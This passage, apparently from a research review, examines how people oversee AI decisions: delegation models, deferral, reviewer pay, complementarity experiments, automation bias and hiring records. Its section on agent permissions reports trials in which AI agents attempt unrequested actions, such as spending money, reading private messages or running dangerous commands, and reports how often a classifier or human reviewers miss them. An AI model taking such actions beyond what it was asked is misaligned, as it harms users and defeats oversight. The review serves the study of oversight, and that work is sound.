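Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this model to AI. The firm now has an AI system that investigates on its behalf, and the person whose effort matters is an employee. One of their examples is a hiring manager who may prefer a candidate other than the one who is best for the firm. Events happen in this order:

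1. The firm gives the final say to either the manager or the AI system.
2. The manager chooses how hard to investigate the candidates.
3. Whichever of the two lacks the final say reports its findings.
4. The manager or the AI system makes the choice.

The firm gains B from hiring the candidate who is best for it and a fraction of that, αB, from hiring the manager's favourite. The manager gains b from hiring the favourite and βb from hiring the firm's best candidate. E is the chance that the AI system identifies the firm's best candidate, and h is the chance that the manager learns enough to choose.

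If the manager has the final say, the firm can expect hαB + (1 − h)EB. The manager picks their favourite option if they have learned enough, and otherwise accepts the AI's suggestion if there is one. If the AI has the final say, the firm can expect EB + (1 − E)hαB, because the manager's work matters only when the AI finds nothing. A manager who expects the AI to decide most cases has less reason to investigate, which Athey and colleagues call falling "asleep at the wheel".

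In an invented example, the firm's best candidate is worth 100 to it and the manager's favourite is worth 90. The manager benefits half as much from the firm's best candidate as from the favourite. Without AI, the manager would learn enough 60 per cent of the time. The cost of the manager's effort rises with the square of h.

| Final say | Chance that the AI finds the best candidate | Chance that the manager learns enough | Expected value to the firm |
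|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | No AI | 60% | 54 |
| Manager | 50% | 45% | 68 |
| AI system | 50% | 30% | 63.5 |
| Manager | 90% | 33% | 90 |
| AI system | 90% | 6% | 90.5 |

With the weaker AI system, the firm does better if the manager decides, even though the manager sometimes hires the wrong person. With the stronger one, the AI system should decide, and the manager nearly stops investigating. The result for the weaker system is fragile because, in this example, a manager with the final say works hard largely to avoid the AI's choice. If the manager valued the firm's best candidate nine-tenths as much as the manager's own favourite, the manager's chance of learning enough would fall from 45 to 33 per cent. The firm would then get about 63.2, slightly less than with the AI system in charge.

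A firm might even prefer a worse AI system. In one special case of the model, a manager without AI would always learn enough. If the manager and the firm want exactly the same thing, the firm gets 100. If the firm then gives the final say to an AI system that succeeds half the time, the manager learns enough only half the time, and the firm gets 75. Improving a very weak system at first leaves the firm worse off, because the manager's chance of learning enough falls as fast as the system's chance of success rises, and the system mostly succeeds where the manager would have succeeded anyway.

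Athey and colleagues distinguish four kinds of AI by who should decide and whether the firm wants the AI to be as good as possible:

- Replacement AI has the final say, and the firm wants it to be as good as possible.
- Augmentation AI advises a person who has the final say, and the firm benefits from improving it because the person's effort falls little in response.
- Unreliable AI has the final say, but the firm deliberately keeps it below its possible performance so that employees go on investigating.
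- Antagonistic AI advises a person who has the final say, and the firm biases it towards choices that the person dislikes, so that the person works harder to avoid them.

The last two are dangerous ways to prevent harm. The model includes payoffs for the firm and the manager but not for job applicants, who would bear some of the harm whenever a tired manager accepted a deliberately bad suggestion. Planted test cases would be a safer way to keep people alert. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, Athey said that AI can in principle correct some hiring biases, but a firm must take care over how it trains the AI and keeps the manager motivated.

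Athey and colleagues offer no data, and direct evidence on who holds decision authority is also scarce. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found such evidence in only 14.

### Sending people the right cases

A firm can split decisions of the same kind between a person and an AI system. In learning to defer, the system is trained both to make decisions and to pass some cases to a person. In an older method, rejection learning, the system passes on the cases where its predictions are least certain, which does not help if the person finds those cases just as hard. Learning to defer also accounts for how well the person does on each kind of case, so the system keeps an uncertain case if the person would probably do worse.

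Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) and tested it with three types of decision-maker. For any given share of cases passed on, it was more accurate than rejection learning, and the best versions beat both the decision-maker alone and an ordinary automated system. It also achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness. These gains require data on how the person decides and on which decisions were right. A lender has little data on which refusals were right, so its system could learn to pass on the wrong applications.

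*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) combines deferral with the costs in the value-of-review formula. A firm that can review only some cases should pick those with the largest expected saving, after deducting the cost of review and of the reviewer's errors, and stop when the saving reaches zero. Suppose one insurance claim has a 10 per cent chance of a 300-dollar error and another has a 3 per cent chance of a 5,000-dollar error. The first is more uncertain, but its expected harm is 30 dollars, compared with 150 for the second. If the reviewer is equally good at both, the reviewer should start with the second. Each further review saves less than the one before, so doubling the number of reviewers usually brings less than twice the benefit.

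Passing cases to a person raises accuracy only if the person is right more often than the system on those cases. An officer who is right on 90 per cent of all cases may be right on only 65 per cent of the hardest ones. If the system is right on 70 per cent of the hardest cases, it should keep them.

Most research of this kind treats a person's ability as fixed. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) criticize work on "algorithmic triage" for this, including a 2020 paper by Mozannar and Sontag. But when a system passes only hard cases to people, they may change their effort or their trust in it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore measured how people respond and used the results to design a policy.

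Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 people to judge whether each of 30 statements was true. The AI model GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers measured how often people were right at each level of this estimate and used the results to calculate the best policy. Under this policy, the AI decides automatically when its estimate is below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, and people decide the remaining cases with the estimate available to them.

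A second experiment with new participants compared five policies. The policy calculated to be best was right 74.9 per cent of the time, about 1.6 percentage points better than full automation. When people decided every case, they were right 72.3 per cent of the time with the AI's estimate and 68.9 per cent without it. People did worse than the AI on cases where the AI was confident, because they trusted their own information too much. Dividing the cases in the best way but hiding the estimate from people gave almost the same accuracy as showing it, at 74.7 per cent. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases well, and very little came from people and AI working on the same case.

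The experiment also found that seeing the AI's estimate reduced people's effort by 9 to 11 per cent on the three measures used, but this did too little damage to justify giving them less information. A 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that effort fell by nearly 40 per cent when people received more precise AI assessments. The "asleep at the wheel" effect is therefore real, but its size varies, so a firm would need to measure it before deliberately choosing a worse AI system.

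Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy would still give people some cases, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. For this estimate, they reused the earlier data on people instead of running a new experiment. The participants were members of the public checking facts for small bonuses, and every error counted the same. An experienced claims handler who can phone the customer has information that these participants lacked.

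### Paying people to check

Reviewers may be able to catch errors but have no good reason to try. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's advice or solve the problem alone. Suppose a loan officer is right 85 per cent of the time and the system 80 per cent, and a correct decision is worth 20 dollars to the officer. Working alone then earns the officer an average of 1 dollar more than accepting the advice, so accepting it is rational if the officer would give up more than a dollar to avoid the extra effort. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions.

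*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose both whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. A worker's gain from checking is the AI's error rate times the chance of detecting an error times the value to the worker of correcting it, minus the cost of checking. This is close to the value-of-review formula, but leaves out wrong overrides. In the paper's example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also bears only 30 per cent of the cost of the worker's effort. Workers will therefore stop checking while the institution still wants them to continue.

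The switch from checking the AI's work to accepting all of it can be sudden, so two workers with almost the same ability to find errors may behave quite differently. Huang and colleagues apply the model to real data only as an illustration. *Counting the Bandages* describes similar behaviour in AI systems that reviewed other AI systems' drafts. When told how often the drafts were wrong, almost every reviewer checked either nothing or everything, and the switch came near the break-even error rate.

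Motivating people to check AI output by paying them more for correct results becomes very expensive as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* for reviewers whose effort the firm cannot see. A reviewer who accepts every output without checking it is right as often as the AI. If the AI is wrong in 1 case out of 100, extra effort can change the result, and so the reviewer's pay, only in that case.

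In a simple version of their model, the catch rate equals the reviewer's effort, and the cost of effort rises with its square. Suppose catching every error would cost the reviewer 3 dollars' worth of effort per case. To get a catch rate of 60 per cent, the firm must pay 90 dollars for each correct result when the AI's error rate is 4 per cent, and 360 dollars when it is 1 per cent. In the insurer's example, review would then cost far more than the harm it prevents. Yin and colleagues also prove that the required pay grows without limit under any other payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final results.

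This result depends on the assumptions that the firm cannot fine reviewers, since pay never falls below zero, and that it pays them according to whether the final answer is right, whether or not they corrected anything. Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by planting errors in a small share of cases and paying a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. With errors planted in 5 per cent of cases in the same example, a bonus of 72 dollars per correction would produce a 60 per cent catch rate. The bonus would cost the firm an average of 2.16 dollars per case, however rarely the AI made mistakes of its own.

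The planted errors must look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests and accept everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people corrected. In their experiments, their method balanced cost and error better than standard methods, but they applied it to data labelling, where the firm can establish the right answer. Planting a convincing error in a business decision with no clear answer would be harder.

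Their work extends what Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the "human-AI contracting paradox". Wharton's summary of that research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, lists three ways a firm might respond: limit its use of advanced AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey and colleagues also arrive at the third option, but by analyzing decision authority rather than pay. Bastani and Cachon's research suggests that a better option is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to check its work.

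### Redesigning the job

A firm that finds hard work too expensive may stop asking for it. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker who can work hard, which guarantees a good result, or do the minimum, which produces one only sometimes. The firm sees the result but not the effort, and it cannot fine the worker. To get hard work, it must pay enough for good results that the worker does not prefer to do the minimum.

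The central assumption is that AI saves people more effort when they do the minimum than when they work hard. A chatbot can produce an acceptable claims report in seconds, for example, but checking the report against the evidence still takes time. People are therefore more tempted to do the minimum.

Suppose a good result is worth 100 to the firm, and hard work always achieves it while minimum effort achieves it 60 per cent of the time. Hard work costs the worker 30, minimum effort costs 10, and the worker could gain 12 elsewhere. The firm must pay 50 for a good result to make hard work worthwhile, so it earns 50 and the worker gains 20 after the cost of effort. AI then cuts the cost of hard work to 25 and of minimum effort to 2. The pay needed to induce hard work rises to 57.5, which would leave the firm 42.5. The firm earns more, 46, by paying a flat wage of 14 and accepting minimum effort.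 The worker then gains 12, so both are worse off even though the work has become easier.

Fahn and colleagues call the two arrangements good jobs and bad jobs. Good jobs include judgement, checking and responsibility for quality, which a firm also needs from a reviewer. A firm could therefore formally keep a human in the loop while making the reviewer's job routine, with low pay and little discretion. A firm that expected a loss from an AI system would not adopt it, but firms often cannot stop employees from using chatbots on their own.

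Experiments on writing and customer support offer some evidence for the central assumption, since AI helped weaker workers most. Fahn and colleagues have not tested the model's predictions. Two of these are that performance pay will fall for workers with poor alternatives, even if their tasks stay the same, and that differences in pay and performance within the same job will shrink.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) study a similar problem and reach a more hopeful result. In their model, people and AI do different tasks in the same investment project. Better AI makes the project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay more to keep the worker trying. Investment may also shift towards projects that AI improves, in which case AI can raise both workers' pay and the demand for workers. A firm that responds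 as Colliard and Zhao expect would pay its reviewers more as its AI system improved, while one that responds as Fahn and colleagues expect might stop paying them to look carefully.

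## Experiments on people who decide with AI or review it

In the insurer example, human review was well worth its cost at a catch rate of 60 per cent and lost money at 5 per cent. The example cannot show which rate is closer to what real reviewers achieve, so researchers have given people AI recommendations and scored the results. Some experiments compare a person working with an AI against each of them working alone. In others, researchers plant errors or biased advice and count how many people notice.

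### Whether the pair beats the better partner

Firms often defend human review by arguing that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity. To meet this standard, the pair must outperform the AI as well as the person. Suppose a loan officer is right 70 per cent of the time, the AI 85 per cent and the two together 80 per cent. The AI has helped the officer, but the lender would make fewer errors if it used the AI alone.

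*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with AI would do better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But the combinations scored 0.23 lower than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

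The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 compared with people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One team in the pool found both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so the AI did best alone. At identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

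Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This skill mattered a great deal because in over 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. If they are right, human review works worst where the AI is more accurate than a firm's staff, which is also where the firm has the strongest reason to use AI.

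The type of task mattered too. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose among fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better on average, but there were too few of these experiments to rule out chance.

Most of the AI in that analysis was older prediction software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which can produce text and images. AI agents find and read new papers and extract the numbers, so the analysis can be kept up to date. By late October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The shortfall therefore remains with newer AI, though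 it is not clearly larger, because the margins of error overlap with those of 2024.

The second figure matters more to a firm, but it is based on much less evidence, because only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. Without the most unusual results, the shortfall shrinks to 0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against combinations, because the analysts pick the better party after seeing the scores, while a firm has to pick in advance. Part of the better party's lead may therefore be luck.

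The averages also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and results varied widely between experiments. The agents may have misread some papers, although a second agent built on a different company's model checked 30 of them and found no wrong averages or sample sizes. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the AI systems in it are probably older than those firms can buy today. If newer systems beat people at more tasks, the 2024 pattern suggests that involving people will more often make the result worse.

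*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for doctors without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors using it had access to much better answers but mostly failed to benefit from them.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes two later trials in which AI did help doctors. In one, GPT-4 improved their decisions about patients' care but made them slower. In the other, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial.

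### A case where people added something

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found complementarity in a common business decision, how much stock to order. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a game based on real sales data. Each played three rounds with a different division of authority in each:

- In one round, a standard stock formula recommended an order, and the person decided.
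- In another, an AI model saw the formula's recommendation and gave its own with reasons, and the person decided.
- In the third, the AI placed the orders, and the person could give it general guidance every four periods.

People who decided with the AI's advice scored 0.53, where a higher score means more profit. That was about 10 per cent higher than the AI alone, which scored 0.48. People with only the formula scored 0.47. When the AI placed the orders under human guidance, the score was 0.46, so people and AI together did better when people had the final say.

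The players' changes to the AI's recommendations suggest why. In one round, some shipments never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as incoming stock. The AI sometimes made the same mistake, and the players ordered more than it recommended. They also adjusted for the seasons when selling blazers and responded to sudden jumps in demand. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and the AI reasoned in much the same way but made different mistakes, so each could catch some of the other's.

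Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30 to 60 per cent of players, depending on the round, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. However, the average gain per player was clear in only one of the three rounds. They also warn that a stronger AI model could narrow or reverse the advantage of leaving the final say with people.

Stock control may suit people unusually well. Players saw customer demand in every period, so they soon learned whether their last order had been too small. By contrast, a loan officer doesn't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

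### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether people try less when their AI is better, as the model of Athey and colleagues predicts. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a job that required mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which candidates were good enough. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to 20 dollars for accuracy.

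Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one of three systems, and told those with a system how accurate it was. The recruiters first practised on 12 applications and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results cover the remaining 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The table combines the average for recruiters without AI with the estimated effect of each system.

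| AI system | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | about 75% | 75% | 30 |
| Better | about 85% | 74% | 19 |
| Always right | over 99% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua's main conclusion is that recruiters with the weaker AI did better than those with the better AI. The evidence for this is too thin to justify buying worse software. The difference in correct decisions is only one percentage point and could easily be chance. The difference was larger on a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but it was only borderline significant.

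The difference between the better AI and the people using it was much larger. The AI alone was right about 85 per cent of the time, but recruiters who used it were right about 74 per cent. In every hundred applications, they must have wrongly overridden good recommendations about ten more times than they corrected bad ones. Even when the AI was always right and the instructions practically said so, recruiters wrongly departed from it about 15 per cent of the time.

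"Asleep at the wheel" is also a misleading description, because recruiters with the better AI spent about as much time on each application as recruiters with no AI. They spent 38 per cent less time than recruiters with the weaker AI, which seems to have made people work harder, perhaps because they had been told to expect mistakes and looked for them. Recruiters with the better AI made an ordinary effort, but it was too little to improve on the AI's decisions.

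In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the better AI were about two percentage points more accurate than those without AI, although this difference could be chance. In his popular account of the experiment, Ethan Mollick goes beyond these results when he writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes and examines this passage.

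The always-right AI raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by 17 percentage points and that of more experienced ones by only 11. With the weaker AI, the experienced recruiters seemed to gain more. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced people relying more on their own judgement, which helps when the AI is poor and does damage when it is excellent. If a firm appoints its most senior staff as reviewers, they could therefore wrongly override the AI more often as it improves.

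### Reviewers and discriminatory advice

Overall accuracy can hide discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied discrimination directly in a larger experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 professionals in personnel and banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

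To get applicants whose real performance they knew, the researchers first asked 528 members of the public to do sums for five minutes and to play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how many sums the chosen person had solved or how much money the person had returned.

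About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" system that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not protect applicants. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. They somewhat favoured women when deciding without AI, treated men and women about equally with the fair system, and favoured men with the generic system. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair system did not remove discrimination by nationality, partly because the professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences. German and Italian professionals each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

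Gaudeul and colleagues do not attribute this to blind trust. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They would mostly have earned more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to give a machine's advice too little weight.

So reviewers can ignore much of an AI system's advice and still pass on its bias. If thousands of decisions each lean slightly towards men, women as a group lose out, even though a reviewer could defend each one. As with the lender's postcodes, the bias shows only when someone compares results for whole groups.

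The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission, concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment differed from real hiring, since participants earned only a few euros and judged people on their ability to add numbers. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have compared the fairness of hiring by people, by AI and by people with AI.

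### How often wrong advice wins

Many laws and company policies address the opposite problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to two kinds of error. People may follow wrong advice, such as a recommendation to refuse a good borrower. They may also miss a problem, such as a credit file that mixes two people's records, because the machine did not flag it.

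In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of those cases and gave up a correct answer in 38.

Those 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all assessments. But the total includes cases where the AI was right or agreed with the expert from the start, so the chance that wrong advice overturned a correct answer was higher. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

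The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. If the lender's software lets officers approve a recommendation with one click but requires a written explanation to override it, the software encourages them to agree.

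*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine recruited people from an online job platform, who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a defendant would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did work that matched their real jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no automation bias. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check carefully.

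This makes it risky to apply laboratory results directly to a trained claims handler. But professionals can still be misled by bad advice, as the pathologists and recruiters were. In another trial described in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not fully protect them.

### One dangerous command

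The experiments so far concern decisions about people or samples. AI agents raise a different problem, because they may ask for permission dozens of times in a single job. For example, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask the user before it runs a command, and a command approved by mistake can delete files or expose secrets.

Anthropic wanted to replace most of these requests with an automated check, called auto mode, in which an AI classifier blocks risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the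 tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), and the automated check blocked 937 (89.0 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. By subtraction, the testers and the check both blocked 137 commands, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

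| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a firm used both a person and the check, and stopped any command that either blocked, it would stop 943, or 89.6 per cent. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check would stop alone, but 76 points more than a person would.

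The table also shows how far the testers' mistakes overlap with the check's. Testers blocked about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 per cent of those that it missed. If the mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people too. A firm would therefore overestimate the benefit of a second reviewer if it relied on the reviewer's overall catch rate.

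Testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. The check's rate did not change with the length of the session. Bainbridge's warning about monitoring applies here, because most requests are harmless and each approval makes the next one more automatic. In the insurer example, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent is just above the break-even rate, while 5 per cent is well below it.

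The testers in the trial were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been more careless than a developer would be with a company's database. But users approve 97 per cent of these requests in ordinary use. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the trial cannot show whether people become more alert after catching one. The trial covered only coding, where a request may be a line of technical text, so its results do not apply directly to loan files or insurance claims.

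Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it had a commercial reason to promote. It does not report how often the check would have blocked harmless commands in the same sessions. Readers need that figure to judge the check's full value, because a system that blocked everything would have a catch rate of 100 per cent.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve one action after another does not produce safe behaviour. But in a blog post, Willison (2026) points out that the check still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, much like the lender's hard limit on payments. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The trial is strong evidence against asking for approval at every step, but it did not test careful review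 of a few important actions.

### Everyday permissions

People may do better with requests they can understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and follow-up work. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Each request described the action in plain language.

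Yan compared three arrangements. Some participants approved or refused every action. Others ruled only on actions that an AI model had flagged. A third group first set their own standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose to allow each kind, forbid it or be asked each time.

| Arrangement | Participants | Requests per person | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
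|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 34 | 18 | 40% |
| AI model flags actions for the person | 44 | 10 | 46% |
| Person sets standing rules | 35 | 11 | 60% |

People who approved every action stopped 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, far more than the testers in Anthropic's trial. This could be partly because more than a third of the actions were unrequested, compared with one in a long session in that trial, and because 18 requests are too few to tire anyone much. If reviewers miss unrequested actions partly because they are rare, that is a reason to plant errors for them to find, as Yin and colleagues proposed.

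Not all of the 40 per cent of actions that went ahead were mistakes. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would be glad of. Excluding the phone call, the approval rate among people who saw every action was about 32 per cent. One person in five let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, so burglars could learn that the house was empty.

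In the second arrangement, the AI model referred actions to a person instead of blocking them. It flagged all seven unrequested actions and three that the task required, but participants approved nearly half of the unrequested ones. The groups were small, so the difference between 40 and 46 per cent may be chance, but there is no sign that flagging made people stricter. A firm can lose much of the benefit of a good detector if a busy employee makes the final decision.

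The standing rules are most relevant to the proposal to divide decisions in advance. Participants put off most of these decisions, choosing "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent later asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The few rules that forbade something blocked it every time. Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment. It suggests that a business should settle the clear cases itself, because a policy that mostly tells staff to use their judgement on each request divides few decisions in advance.

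Participants felt well in control under all three arrangements, including the one that stopped the least, so surveying reviewers' confidence is a poor test of oversight. Two weaknesses of the study are that the money was imaginary and that Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later instead of assigning them at random. After a correction for multiple comparisons, that group did reliably worse than people who approved every action, but not reliably worse than the group with flagged actions.

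### Designs that helped

In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, too few for a clear result. The 2026 finding fits the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where most of the gain came from giving people the right cases. The experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the division caused the improvement.

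In another design, people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can agree. According to *Trusting the Tool*, it reduces over-reliance on AI. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer would have done alone, which a firm could use to measure how often the AI corrects people and how often it misleads them. However, the reviewer has to do the whole task, and the loan officer with nine minutes a file might have time to do that only for a sample.

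Studies differ on whether explanations from the AI help. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by more when the AI explained itself. Other studies have found that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone, which could explain the different results. For example, "refused because of a missed payment in March" helps if the officer can look for the payment on the bank statement, but the officer can't check a list of percentages showing how much each factor mattered.

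Designers could also change which recommendations people see. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess (2024) note that designers usually train a system to predict outcomes well rather than to improve its user's decisions. They model what a person would decide without a recommendation and whether the person would comply with one, because a recommendation is useful only if it changes a decision for the better.

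Suppose a loan officer is right about 90 per cent of salaried applicants and 60 per cent of self-employed ones, while the system is right about 80 per cent of both. If the officer follows every recommendation, accuracy rises to 80 per cent for the self-employed but falls to 80 per cent for the salaried. If the system gives recommendations only for the self-employed, the officer stays at 90 per cent for the salaried and reaches 80 per cent for the self-employed. With equal numbers of each, the average is 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the officer alone and 80 per cent for the system alone.

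McLaughlin and Spiess tested their approach in an online experiment that simulated hiring, and argue that the approach helps explain why some recommendation systems worked better than others. The loan example assumes that the officer infers nothing from the lack of a recommendation. An officer who took it as a sign that the file was fine might check salaried applicants less carefully than before. The lender could test for this by withholding recommendations from a random sample of files of both kinds and comparing how well the approved loans are repaid.

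## Records and surveys from workplaces

Most participants in these experiments made decisions for a small bonus, and no real borrower or job applicant suffered if they were wrong. Records from firms cover staff decisions that had real consequences. These records are harder to interpret, because staff choose when to overrule an AI system and may pick cases that were already unusual. Some firms have avoided this problem by randomly assigning staff or applicants to different arrangements.

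### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) is one of the best records of people overruling a machine, though it predates today's AI. It covers 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms bought an online test whose algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier workers with similar answers had performed. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire anyone they liked.

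The firms' main problem was turnover. Half of the workers left within about 99 days, and every firm paid for their training. At locations where managers overruled the test about as often as average, introducing it lengthened workers' stays by about 26 per cent. At locations where managers overruled it one standard deviation more often than average, the gain was about 9 per cent.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired someone over an available applicant with a better test rating. On average, managers made about 22 per cent of the exceptions open to them. Managers whose rate was about ten percentage points higher hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. This suggests that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have made better hires.

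The result has other possible explanations. The records don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have overruled the test. But the result held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as hires. The green applicants might also have been unusually weak in some months. To check, the researchers compared people hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over and hired later. Once hired, green applicants who had been passed over for red ones stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red ones did. The difference was small and uncertain for green applicants passed over for yellow ones. Where the researchers had data on output, they found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

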